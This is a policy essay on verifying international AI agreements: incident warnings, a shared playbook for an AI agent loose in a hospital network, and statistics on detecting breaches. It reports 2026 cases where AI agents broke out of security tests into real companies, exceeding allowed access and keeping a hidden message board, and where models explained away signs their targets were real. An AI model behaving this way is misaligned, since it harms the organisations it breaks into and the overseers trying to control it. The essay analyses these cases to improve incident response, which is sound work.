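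Aviation offers a partial model for encouraging states to report AI incidents. International rules require near misses to be investigated as well as accidents, to learn from them rather than to assign blame. State A and State B could similarly agree that a warning is not an admission of fault and that neither will use the fact of a prompt warning against the other. State B will not promise to forgive an incident that kills its citizens, and it shouldn't, but it can promise that it will always respond more harshly if State A conceals an incident than if State A warns it.

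False warnings are the opposite danger. State A could invent an incident to make State B shut down a useful system, or to watch how State B reacts. Worse, State A could attack on purpose and then use the line to blame a runaway model. For at least the first few hours, State B's utility would look the same whether or not the attack was deliberate. To lie, a state would have to prepare a false incident record before sending its first message, because the hash ties it to one version, and that record would have to match the logs, the checkpoints and the staff's accounts. This makes a false story harder to maintain, though an intelligence service with months to prepare might manage it. Until it can verify the message, State B should treat it as a claim and keep its own defences running.

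Honest warnings can also reveal sensitive information. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, found weaknesses in internet cryptography. Neither company reported any harm, but such flaws could expose other countries' systems, so they meet at least two of the tests in the redrafted clause if AI research counts as an incident at all. State A might want to warn State B so that both can replace the affected algorithms, but State B's codebreakers would learn where to look even if State A only named the algorithms. State A could say which systems to replace and leave out the method, though a capable rival might work it out.

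The most likely failure is more mundane than these. A company finds a problem and spends three days deciding whether to tell anyone. Gomez and colleagues point out that developers are almost the only people who can see most AI hazards early, and have the least reason to report them. Suppose a State A developer discovers a theft at 09:00 on Tuesday, consults its lawyers, and tells its government at 09:00 on Friday. The government warns State B six hours later and considers that very quick. But under the redrafted clause, the time is counted from the discovery on Tuesday. The warning therefore took 78 hours, and State A is in breach by 54 hours.

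State A will say this is unfair, because it could not report what it did not know. State B's best reply is that only State A can fine the developer or give its engineers a way to bypass their managers and report, and that State A has no reason to do either if the company's delay has no consequences for State A. The audit trail helps to establish when staff noticed the incident. If the developer has to log an incident on the day its staff notice it, that day's root fixes the entry in place, and the developer cannot later change the date of discovery from Tuesday to Friday. If an engineer never makes the entry, the log has no record of the incident, and State B would need to hear about it from someone who was there.

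## Writing and rehearsing a shared playbook

A shared playbook settles as many decisions as possible before an incident. Suppose a duty officer in State B reads a hotline message at three in the morning saying that an AI agent from State A is inside a hospital's network. The officer has to decide whom to wake, whether to tell the hospital to unplug its machines, and what to tell a journalist who calls. Few people would make those decisions well at that hour while dealing with a rival government. The playbook therefore sets severity levels, names the people responsible, and lists the steps for containing the harm, preserving evidence, telling others in the right order and reviewing the incident afterwards.

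### An agent in a hospital network

The following incident is invented. A developer in State A gives an AI agent several days to collect medical images for a research project. The agent gets into the network of a 600-bed hospital in State B, copies files and slows down the system that schedules operations. The developer's monitoring staff notice at 02:00 UTC.

The severity level comes first, because it determines how fast everything else has to happen. The two states could agree on four levels:

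- **Minor:** an agent tried to enter a system it had no permission to use, and failed.
- **Moderate:** it got in, but no essential service is at risk.
- **Serious:** it has disrupted an essential service, or could do so within a day.
- **Extreme:** people have died or probably will, or the agent is spreading across many sites.

Words are safer than numbers for describing an incident's severity. In Chinese emergency plans, level I is the worst, while on the US government's scale for cyber incidents, level 5 is the worst. If a message said only "level 1", one duty officer could treat the incident as an emergency and the other as minor.

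At 02:00 the developer doesn't know whether the slow scheduling system endangers patients. The playbook should put an incident at the higher level when its severity is unclear, so this one begins as serious. Either state can raise the level alone, but both have to agree to lower it. This rule will cause some unnecessary night calls.

Each state names an incident lead who can give orders without waiting for a minister. The developer names an engineer who can stop any agent without asking a manager, and the hospital names a doctor, because clinical staff know which machines keep patients alive. One person on each side looks after the evidence and does nothing else, because anyone who is also repairing systems will always have something more urgent to do. Every post has a deputy.

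The engineer should pause the agent rather than delete it, by cutting its network access, cancelling any passwords it used and saving a copy of its working state. State B's lead may want to disconnect the whole hospital, which would shut the agent out but also cut doctors off from test results and drug records. The playbook therefore lets the doctor decide what to disconnect and in what order. State A's engineers can advise by telephone, but they don't get access to the hospital's network, because State B would then be letting in people from State A to deal with an agent that also came from State A.

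The developer saves the agent's instructions, the record of its actions, the model version and the settings. The hospital saves its access logs and copies of the affected machines. Both suspend routine deletion, hash their files and exchange the hashes before either sees the other's evidence, so neither can later change its files to fit the other's without being detected. Patient records stay in the hospital.

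The hospital should hear first, because it can act. The developer calls it directly while State A sends the hotline message, since a warning relayed through two governments could take hours. Other organisations that the agent may have reached are told next, then the patients whose files it copied, and then the public. If the news leaks, both governments immediately fill in the time and place on a short statement they drafted when they wrote the playbook, and publish it.

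| Time since discovery | State A and its developer | State B and the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| First hour | Pause the agent and save its state; call the hospital; send the hotline message | Confirm receipt; wake the doctor; isolate the scheduling system; stop deleting logs |
| First day | Look for other agents doing the same thing; send hashes of the evidence; send an update every six hours | Send hashes of the hospital's logs; warn other hospitals; check that operations can go ahead safely |
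| First month | Hand over the agreed evidence; explain the cause; fix the developer's controls | Tell affected patients; hand over the agreed logs; repair the network |

The month ends with a joint review. It should list the facts both sides accept, the facts they dispute and the missing evidence, and give a date for each promised repair.

### Playbooks that already exist

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* in January 2025. About 150 specialists from governments and companies helped develop it, partly through two tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an invented incident. The voluntary playbook explains what companies should report about an attack on an AI system, how to send the report, and how CISA will check the information and pass it on. Labels on each report show who may see it.

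CISA's playbook mainly covers attacks on AI systems, so it is less suited to intrusions by them. It also relies on a 2015 law that protects companies from some legal risks when they share information about cyber threats. That law lapsed on October 1, 2025, and Congress took six weeks to revive it. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 extended the playbook's approach by calling for a centre where operators of critical infrastructure could share information about AI threats, and for CISA to add AI to its general incident-response playbooks.

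*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes incident guidelines that a Chinese national standards committee issued in September 2025 for companies offering generative AI services. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and divide the work into four phases: preparing for incidents, watching for early signs, responding and rebuilding. China's national emergency plan also lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. But Zhang and colleagues consider preparation for catastrophic AI incidents underdeveloped, because the current rules mostly address harmful content and ordinary security problems.

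American and Chinese negotiators would therefore start with two national playbooks that overlap substantially, but neither explains how an American engineer would contact a Chinese hospital.

Emergency responders from Israel and Jordan have written a joint procedure for using social media after an earthquake, which could hit both countries at once and knock out ordinary communications. *The Race to Save Lives* (Simon, Adini et al., 2014) describes an exercise that tested the procedure on a university campus in Israel. Two mixed teams of eight Israelis and Jordanians searched for 22 students playing casualties. Both teams had radios and mobile phones, but only one could also use Facebook and Twitter.

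The team with social media found 21 casualties and the other found 19, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap in speed was larger, with an average of 27 minutes to reach a casualty compared with 40. However, the organisers and some of the casualties were posting clues about locations on social media, so the team with access to it had more information. Both teams included responders from both countries, so the exercise did not show whether a joint procedure works better than two separate national ones. It did show that responders from countries with a difficult history could work under one command structure during an hour-long exercise on a campus.

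Simon (2026), in *The Crowd in the Machine*, argues that AI companies, cloud providers and regulators now need a procedure of this kind. It would include a common definition of a reportable incident, a preserved record of evidence and agreed terms for independent access to that record. Simon helped write the Israeli-Jordanian procedure, so he is not a neutral judge of it, but the incidents of summer 2026 support his argument.

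### The July break-ins

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system. The company had also reported the intrusion to the police. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face did not know whose agent it was.

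OpenAI did not know either. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents got into Hugging Face's production systems on July 11, but OpenAI's security alert came only on July 19. Staff connected the two incidents the next day. OpenAI then notified Hugging Face and publicly named itself on July 21.

Once OpenAI had made the connection, it moved about as fast as clause 3 would require, but the trouble came earlier. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know about the message board. Their staff rebuilt the affected service, which also wiped the board, and the tests resumed. By July 8, the agents had a new board running.

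Two items in the invented playbook address this. A named incident lead would have been the obvious person for the May team to tell, and an evidence keeper would have copied the message board before anyone rebuilt the service. OpenAI could still date the first message to May 12, so a record evidently survived, but a company with poorer logs might have lost it.

Hugging Face, the victim, wanted to use leading AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but The Record reports that the models' safety filters blocked the work because it contained attack commands. Its staff switched to an open model that they ran themselves. OpenAI later gave the company access without the restrictive filters. A playbook could include pre-arranged access of this kind for hospitals and other likely victims, which would cost little and save hours.

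The two companies' first accounts also differed on how the agents had got in. On July 24, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were pressing OpenAI for details and that the company had promised a technical report but given no date. OpenAI published the report, which was its own review rather than a joint one, on August 26, 36 days after it had named itself. The invented playbook allows 30 days for a joint review.

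Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company checked its own tests in response to OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic began the review on Thursday, July 23, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By Friday, staff had identified three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations, the earliest in April. On Monday, they notified the three organisations and Irregular, which had built the test environments. Anthropic made the incidents public on Thursday, July 30.

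Anthropic deserves credit for looking for intrusions before any victim complained. The two organisations it had reached by July 30 had not noticed them, and it was still trying to contact the third. But under the redrafted clause 3, a warning based on Friday's findings was due on Saturday. The weekend would be a poor excuse for delay in a case involving a hospital, and a playbook that names deputies should remove that excuse.

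The first account was also incomplete. In August, while collecting records for METR, the outside evaluator, Anthropic found a set of test runs that its search had missed, which included a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search from about 141,000 records to 481 million and found no others as serious. In July, Anthropic had called the incidents closer to operational failures because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew part of that explanation and concluded that the models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that the systems were real.

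A quick disclosure will often contain mistakes like these, but waiting two months for a better one would have left the victims exposed. The playbook can reduce the damage by requiring that the first notice leave out theories about the cause and by setting a date for a corrected account.

Other incidents raised the question of who should disclose an incident first. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that on August 4 the UK AI Security Institute reported unauthorised actions by a Claude model during the institute's tests. The institute made the report because it was running the model. In September, Reuters revealed that OpenAI agents had been writing on a dormant German website since May, and OpenAI acknowledged it the next day. Meta and Google also confirmed break-ins by their models during tests, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another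 company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). Simon points out that OpenAI acknowledged that no agreed standard governs such disclosures. OpenAI published its own framework on September 16, but it does not bind other companies.

### A leak and a head start

In the July cases, the people in danger often learned of it too late. Telling many people early also has drawbacks, as the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, found in October. According to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026), researchers auditing PHP with OpenAI and Google models found and reported two critical flaws, and PHP shipped emergency fixes on October 21.

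Word leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would move faster than the fixes. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By October 26, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass exploitation.

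A rough calculation shows why such secrets are short-lived. Suppose each organisation that knows about a flaw has a 1% chance of leaking it each day. The chance that the secret lasts a week is about 3% if 50 organisations know (0.99³⁵⁰) and about 70% if five do (0.99³⁵). The 1% is a guess, but the difference between five and 50 would be large at any plausible rate. A playbook should keep the first circle small and assume that even it may leak. For a flaw in hospital software, that means having the public warning and some temporary protection ready before anyone tells the second circle.

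Anthropic and OpenAI told few others, including the US government, about the weaknesses in internet cryptography before announcing them on December 5. On December 2, the National Security Agency urged the most sensitive US networks to speed up their switch to the newer standards. The US also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed the discovery was valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

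This disclosure set a good example in some ways. Two competitors issued a joint statement about their separate discoveries, withheld their methods, and said when they would replace their own cryptography. But they did not name the algorithms, so a hospital could not tell which of its systems were affected. The vagueness also left room for alarm. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) reported a sharp fall in Bitcoin's price, although the *Financial Times* had found that the research did not break RSA-2048, a widely used standard.

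The order of disclosure is harder to defend between rivals. If State A's companies tell State A about a weakness first, it can start repairing its own networks before State B is warned, but its spies may also start using the weakness. State B would probably accept a short delay if the playbook fixed its length, for example at seven days. State A might still wait longer than agreed, and State B would have trouble proving when State A first knew.

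### What a rehearsal should measure

Until two states rehearse a playbook, they are mostly guessing how tired people will behave. State A and State B can start with a tabletop exercise on the hospital incident, then make unannounced calls at night, and eventually release a harmless test agent in a copy of a hospital network. Each exercise should produce numbers that the two states can compare with those from the previous exercise.

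The time to acknowledgement is the easiest to record, but its average can mislead. If State B acknowledges nine calls in five minutes each and the tenth in nine hours, the average is 58.5 minutes, which would meet a one-hour limit. The states should report the slowest acknowledgement and the share of calls that met the limit, which here is nine in ten.

They should also measure the share of contacts they can reach. Suppose a quarter of the people on the list change jobs every year, and a warning has to pass through four of them. After six months, the chance that all four are still in their posts is 0.75², or about 56%. If each post also has a deputy, who leaves at the same rate but independently, the chance that every post still has someone on the list rises to about 93%. Updating the list every three months would also help, as would giving each post a telephone number that passes to the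 next holder.

To test how well the teams preserve evidence, the organisers can plant 40 known items, such as a log entry on a hospital server or a particular instruction to the agent. A week later, they ask both sides to produce the items with matching hashes. If the teams recover 34, they have preserved 85%. If the six missing items all come from the first hour, the teams probably started repairs before they copied anything.

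Other useful measures include the time from discovery to pausing the agent and the number of statements in the first notice that later proved wrong. To find out whether the playbook helps, the organisers could run the same incident with two similar teams and give only one the playbook. The Israeli-Jordanian exercise had that basic design. The comparison would be fairer if both teams received the same clues, but one pair of teams would still not prove much.

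Exercises also need to cover a range of incidents, since a team that rehearses only hospital incidents will get good only at handling those. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (August 2026), Mengesha, Collins and colleagues propose a way to choose what to prepare for without guessing which crisis is most likely. They collected scenarios about loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyber-attacks. They then asked which government capabilities would help in each, whether a government could improvise them in time, and what side effects they might have.

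Two coordination capabilities, getting institutions moving and acting jointly with other countries, ranked highest under nearly every rule for setting priorities. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to change the course of a crisis. Getting institutions moving could do that in just 4% of scenarios, while containing an AI system already in use could do it in 32%, the highest share. This fits the hospital case, where someone has to stop the agent in addition to running the telephone call well.

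The evidence is thin because the researchers rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, none more than twice, and gave the ratings themselves. They treat the ranking as tentative. They advise choosing a lead institution for each type of crisis in advance and checking that its contacts with laboratories, suppliers and foreign regulators work, which takes little enough effort to be worth doing anyway. They cite research by Chatham House, a British think tank, which found that governments built such networks during the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyber-attack and the COVID pandemic rather than beforehand.

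### What rivals will leave out

A rival can use a detailed playbook to find a state's weaknesses. If it shows that State B has only one specialist for hospital networks, an attacker knows whom to keep busy. Mengesha and colleagues reply that an adversary could work out such gaps anyway. That argument is reasonable for a general list of government functions, but much less so for a list of machines that a hospital cannot disconnect. The shared document should give posts and contact numbers, and each state should keep the rest in a private annex. Its rival can then judge the quality of the annex only by watching how the state performs in exercises.

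Plans also go out of date. The US government based a list of emergency capabilities on 15 planning scenarios from the mid-2000s, 12 of which involved terrorism. Mengesha and colleagues complain that those scenarios kept shaping the list long after the threats had changed. A playbook written for one agent in one hospital might not help much against hundreds of agents that share what they learn, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

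National laws can prevent states from sharing evidence. China's Data Security Law, for example, forbids organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval. Privacy law may keep the hospital from releasing logs that contain patients' names. If State B's police open a criminal case, they may seize the servers and forbid anyone to discuss them. The two states should agree in advance that they can always share a small package of evidence, such as times, network addresses and hashes, and change their laws where necessary. Anything more sensitive could go to the sealed facility they use for checking secret work.

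Even with the law settled, State A may hand over the record of the agent's actions but withhold the more important evidence, the agent's instructions, by claiming that they are a trade secret. It would have a strong reason to claim this if an intelligence agency gave the instructions. Outside investigators only partly solve this problem. METR and Redwood Research investigated the July incident at OpenAI's offices, but Simon notes that OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. Anthropic's later agreement with METR looks stronger, since it gives METR eight weeks, with a possible extension, and lets employees share confidential information. A playbook cannot force State A to be candid, but it can require State A to list each item it withholds and lodge a hash of it. The review would then record exactly what is missing, and State A could not later replace an item with a more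 flattering version.

The victim's evidence is often the most valuable for verification because State A does not control it. Suppose State A's log shows the agent pausing at 02:20, but the hospital's log shows it copying files at 02:50. One clock may be wrong, the pause may have failed, or a second agent may have been running. The joint review can test each explanation against the preserved copies. If neither side had kept any, the two governments would have no way to resolve their disagreement over the logs.

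The review can also check whether State A's audit trail includes the agent's job. If the agent ran at a declared site and the job is missing, State B has found an unrecorded job without searching for one. If ten incidents in a row lead back to properly logged jobs, State B can be somewhat more confident in the log. But even if those incidents were a random sample of State A's jobs, the 95% confidence limit would still allow for up to 26% of jobs to be missing from the log. The sample isn't random, because a secret training run that never touches an outside network, such as a hospital's, will never cause an incident there.

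## Combining the methods and judging the evidence

State B now has five sources of evidence about State A, and no single one covers a whole clause of the example agreement:

| Method | Clause 1: declare large sites and runs | Clause 2: outside test before release | Clause 3: warning within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | The declared chips are there and working; little about what they computed | Little, unless an employee mentions a release that skipped the test | Whether the site matches the incident report |
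| Audit trail | Size and dates of the logged runs, and whether anyone edited them later | Whether the test came first, on the same weights that the developer released | When staff logged the discovery |
| Independent evaluation | A hint at most, such as a model too capable for any declared run | What the model did in the tests, but not the most it could do | Whether the model can repeat what it did in the incident |
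| Hotline | Occasionally, a site or run that State A had not declared | Dangers that the test missed | That a warning came, and when |
| Shared playbook | Whether the job behind an incident is in the log | Whether the model in the incident was the one the team tested | Whether both sides' records give the same times |

Clause 2 is the easiest to verify. A release is usually public, and for each released model State A has to prove that an outside team tested it first. Clauses 1 and 3 are much harder to verify because they also require State A to prove a negative, namely that it has no undeclared site and has concealed no incident.

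### What three checks catch together

Suppose State A breaks clause 1 and State B has three independent ways to notice. Every input in this example and the ones that follow is invented. Inspections catch a breach 50% of the time, checks of the audit trail 60%, and power meters 40%. The breach escapes only if all three miss it:

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.12

Together they catch 88% of breaches, though the best of them catches only 60% alone.

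But all three work only at declared sites. If half of all breaches happen elsewhere, the system catches half of 88%, or 44%. A fourth check that caught 50% of breaches at declared sites would raise the total to just 47%, while a weaker method that caught 30% of breaches at undeclared sites would raise it to 59%. State B should therefore spend its next million on undeclared sites, even if the tools for finding breaches there are poor.

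The 44% also depends on State A choosing where to cheat without considering detection. Baker and colleagues instead assume that a cheat takes whichever route is least likely to lead to discovery. The whole system is then only about as good as its weakest part. If nothing covers undeclared sites, State A puts every breach there and State B catches none of them. The one exception Baker and colleagues allow is when the safest route costs too much. A secret data centre is expensive, so State A might risk cheating at a declared one.

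The multiplication can also give the wrong result when one fault affects every check. Suppose that in 20% of cases a corrupt official warns State A before every check, and all three fail. The system then catches only 0.8 × 88%, or about 70%, of cases. Even with ten more checks, State B could not catch more than 80% if the same official knew about all of them.

### What an alarm means

Catching most breaches does not make most alarms real. Suppose State A is in breach in 2% of State B's reviews, and the 88% system raises a false alarm in 5% of the others. In 1,000 reviews there are 20 breaches, of which the system catches about 18. It also raises 49 false alarms in the 980 honest cases. State B gets about 67 alarms, and only about 18 of them are real:

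chance of a breach after an alarm = (0.02 × 0.88) / (0.02 × 0.88 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 26%

For the 44% system, the figure is 15%. Silence from that system isn't very reassuring either, because it only lowers the chance of a breach from 2% to about 1.2%.

The 5% is the false-alarm rate of the whole system. If each of the three checks had its own 5% rate, at least one would go off in 14% of honest cases, and an alarm would mean only an 11% chance of a breach. State B could instead wait until two checks go off. If each check has a false-alarm rate of 1.7%, which gives the system a rate of about 5% when one alarm is enough, two alarms together mean a 92% chance of a breach. But State B would then catch only half of all breaches.

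The result also depends heavily on the 2%, which nobody can measure. State B's defence ministry might believe that State A is cheating in 20% of cases, while its foreign ministry puts the figure at 0.5%. After the same alarm, the defence ministry should think a breach 81% likely and the foreign ministry 8%. Both calculations are correct, and a better power meter would not resolve the disagreement for some time.

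### From a question to a judgement

If the chance of a breach after an alarm is 26%, punishing State A after every alarm would be wrong about three times in four. But State B shouldn't ignore an alarm, because it makes a breach thirteen times as likely as before. The sensible response is a graded inquiry, in which each step is more demanding than the last and State B takes it only if the previous answer was unsatisfactory.

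| Step | Chance of a bad result if State A is honest | Chance of a bad result if State A is cheating | Chance of a breach after a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 5% | 88% | 26% |
| Question | 20% | 60% | 52% |
| Records challenge | 10% | 60% | 87% |
| Visit | 5% | 50% | 98% |

The last column starts from the 2% and updates it with each result in turn. It assumes that an honest state that fails one step by bad luck is no more likely to fail the next. That is generous, because a badly run data centre might fail them all.

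State B should ask for an explanation first because many anomalies have innocent causes, such as a faulty meter or a mislabelled job. Baker and colleagues recommend that a standing commission of experts from both sides handle such questions, as in arms control. In this example, the chance of a breach is still about 15% after a convincing answer, if a cheating state can give one 40% of the time, so State B should keep the case open.

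In a records challenge, State B names particular hashes and State A has to produce the data behind them. State B can also draw more samples than usual from the suspect site. Similarly, when a plant's figures don't add up, the IAEA may have the operator measure the whole inventory again. This is slow and expensive, so operators have a good reason to keep accurate records. If the tests in the sealed facility normally give only a yes or a no, the two states could agree to release a little more information in a disputed case.

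Inspectors should know which racks and which week they want to examine before they travel. If State A refuses to let them in, the agreement can treat the refusal itself as a breach.

Baker and colleagues also list a precautionary pause, which means switching off the suspect chips during the investigation. State B will like this more than State A does. If an alarm alone triggered a pause, three out of four pauses would idle an honest site, so a pause makes sense only when the evidence is already strong or the danger is extreme.

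All of this has to happen quickly. Nuclear inspectors can estimate how long a state would need to make enough material for one bomb and schedule their visits to fit. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, observe that nobody can predict AI progress well enough to schedule inspections this way. Clause 1 does provide a rough guide, since a site with 100,000 H100s needs 29 days for a declarable run. An inquiry that allows three days for the question, seven for the records and fourteen for the visit would end five days before the run did, if both started on the same day.

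What remains is a political judgement, and it can be an uncomfortable one. Suppose State A failed the first two steps but the inspectors found nothing. The chance of a breach is then about 77%. Whether to act depends on the cost of each possible mistake. If *C* is the cost of acting against an honest state and *L* is the cost of letting a real breach continue, acting is worthwhile when the chance of a breach is above

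*C* / (*C* + *L*)

State B loses almost nothing by asking a question, so it can ask one on slight evidence. If leaving the agreement by mistake would be four times as bad as tolerating a breach for a while longer, State B should leave only if it thinks the probability of a breach is above 80%. At 98% it would leave, and at 77% it would stay and keep looking. Ministers will disagree about the "four times", and they should, because no instrument can measure it. George Shultz, then US secretary of state, told the Senate in 1988, "There is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification" (quoted by Harack and colleagues). He was defending the treaty that abolished American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, and thought its checks were good enough.

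State B also has to decide whom to blame, because a company may have broken the rules without its government's knowledge. If State A reported the problem over the hotline before State B's alarm went off, that is decent evidence that State A's government was not behind it.

Rival states will not accept each other's word on these judgements. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a draft treaty under which the United States and China would each run a separate verification effort, using shared declarations, monitoring data and inspection results. A neutral body would worry the inspected state less, because it would have less reason to steal secrets, but it would take longer to set up and would have no intelligence service of its own.

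### How independent the six approaches are

The 88% figure came from multiplying probabilities, which works only if the checks fail for unrelated reasons. Baker and colleagues made the most ambitious claim of such independence in 2025, when they proposed six "largely independent" approaches to verifying activity that uses thousands of AI chips for months. Each approach, once fully built, is meant to verify compliance by itself. To do that, it must establish that the declared work took place as described and obeyed the rules, that the known data centres were used for nothing else, and that there are no hidden ones.

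| Approach | How it would work | Weak point it shares with others |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of what they computed | Older chips lack the features, so someone must find them by other means |
| Network taps | Devices copy data passing between chips, for comparison with the declared work | Depends on trusted computers to analyse the data |
| Physical sensors | Meters show how much computing took place, and re-runs test the declared work | Depends on the same trusted computers |
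| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a protected channel | A small, loyal team; fewer staff as AI takes over |
| Interviews | Staff give themselves away through inconsistencies | The same team |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and hacking | The same team for spies, though not for intercepts |

On a strict test of independence, the six approaches look more like three or four. Taps and sensors measure different things, but a cheat who corrupted the facility that analyses data from both could defeat them together. Chips that block forbidden work would deal with hidden sites, but someone would first have to find the older chips and the chip factories. Baker and colleagues expect people and satellites to find them, and accept that the chip-based approach is only partly a backup for the others.

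The three approaches that rely on people (whistleblowing, interviews and foreign spying) have the most in common. Published lists credit 287 contributors for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. If each person had a 1% chance of revealing a violation (an invented figure), the chance that at least one would do so is 94% for a team of 287 and 18% for a hand-picked team of 20. Hand-picking a team makes whistleblowing less likely, and it also selects people who can lie well in interviews and are hard for foreign spies to recruit. All three approaches would weaken together if AI agents replaced most of the engineers.

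Dependence can also help the verifier. Someone who wants to defeat the security features in a chip needs specialists, and one expert the team interviewed thought the United States had only 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, counting graduate students, any of whom could become a whistleblower. A state that builds a data centre underwater to hide it from satellites may have to hire one of the few companies that know how. In these cases, evading one method makes another more likely to succeed, so multiplying the methods' separate chances of missing a violation underestimates the chance of detection.

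Baker and colleagues list what was still missing in 2025. For the chips, nobody had a way to verify what code was running if the owner disguised it, or to confirm that a finished chip matched its published design. Leading chips would also need new security hardware, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. For the taps, the missing pieces included suitable devices, software to check whether a cluster had run only the declared work, and the trusted computers. For the sensors, researchers still needed tests for data designed to fool a re-run, a good way to predict how much power a job should use, and tamper-proof server cases.

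Most of these problems were getting little or no attention. The funding identified was $4.1 million in 2024 for one family of devices, and another $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025. In 2026, Kimpson's power-meter experiment and the cable recorder from Cankaya and colleagues began to address two of the gaps.

The study is based on a literature review and 18 interviews. The researchers could outline a plausible answer to every difficulty they found, which is encouraging, but answers that look plausible on paper have often failed in computer security. For example, the researchers note that a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security chip in 2020. The study therefore gives good reason to research the six approaches, but rather weak evidence that they will work.

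### Which agreements could be verified, and how soon

Harack and colleagues, a large group led from Oxford, asked a broader question in July 2025. They took several kinds of agreement and judged whether states could verify each one immediately, or after five years of serious effort:

| Agreement | In 2025 | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for an international project | Yes | Yes |
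| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Share AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies in computing systems | No | Maybe |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Clauses 1 and 2 both involve rules about computing in data centres, so on this estimate the two states signed them several years too early. Under clause 3, passing on a warning resembles sharing knowledge of risks, which states can already do, but proving that nobody hid an incident is closer to emergency detection, for which even five years might not be enough.

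The main distinction is whether the verifier needs to know what a computer did. For work that is not very sensitive, features in recent Nvidia chips can already provide some proof of this on a small scale, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Effective AI Governance Requires Verification* (2025). Work involving state secrets would require much more secure data centres.

Verification works least well for weapons because inspecting them exposes too much. To prove that software cannot fire a drone, a state would have to show a rival how the drone works, and it could still install different software the next day.

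The group deliberately assumed a hard case, in which developers could spread training across many small data centres with little loss, AI methods would improve quickly, armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, and a treaty might have to cover even that work. An agreement that left out military sites might therefore be verifiable sooner. But the five years start only once the serious effort begins.

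The Oxford and RAND studies are both optimistic, but they are better read as one school of thought than as independent evidence. Miles Brundage contributed to both, and the Oxford study's lead author gave the RAND team feedback.

Both teams agree that methods based on people can start first. Scher and Thiergart estimate that whistleblower programmes and interviews could be ready in under a year, while a system in which AI examines secret data and reports only the verdict would take one to four years. Harack and colleagues caution against relying only on people, since staff can be unreliable and create openings for espionage by rivals. This suggests that State A and State B could begin with interviews and protected reporting channels in the first year, and keep the numbers of chips and operations in clause 1 open to revision as the hardware arrives.

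### Whether a deal needs verification

Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse argue that an international deal on AI will succeed only if each rival can confirm that the others are keeping to it. They quote Vice President JD Vance, who said he did not know whether the US would pause AI development if the risks became intolerable, partly because China might carry on. Early twentieth-century naval treaties managed without inspections, but only because governments thought nobody could hide a fleet under construction, and an AI training run is much easier to hide.

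Many useful steps need no deal, however. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) call for the two countries to take parallel measures, an idea they credit to Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Each government would adopt the tests and safeguards it thinks wise, whatever the other does, and tell the other about them. Their model is the 2024 statement in which Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Each side already wanted that, so officials negotiated only when and where to announce it.

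The proposal is deliberately modest. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, favors agreements that place some limits on both countries' AI, and the analyst Paul Triolo hopes for agreed red lines and a way to manage crises. MacCarthy and Schonander think both goals are too ambitious until regular contact has built some trust. Even contact can go wrong, as it did in Geneva in May 2024, when the US sent technical experts, China sent political and foreign-policy officials, and the talks drifted into politics and trade.

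Parallel measures work as long as each state benefits from its own caution. State A has good reason to test its models for help with biological weapons, whatever State B does, because a pathogen released by a terrorist would reach State A's own citizens. It has no such reason to hold back a training run while State B goes ahead. Neither president could check whether the other was keeping to the nuclear statement, and this matters little only because breaking it would be so foolish. Verification is worthwhile when a state has to give something up to keep its promise, as it clearly would by observing a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for a frontier model.

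At the Shenzhen meeting in November 2026, President Trump opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, though he also said that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, had already seen early signs of a move away from multilateral rules in Vance's Paris speech of February 2025, in which he warned that too much regulation could paralyse AI development. The US and China also disagree about how much say the United Nations should have.

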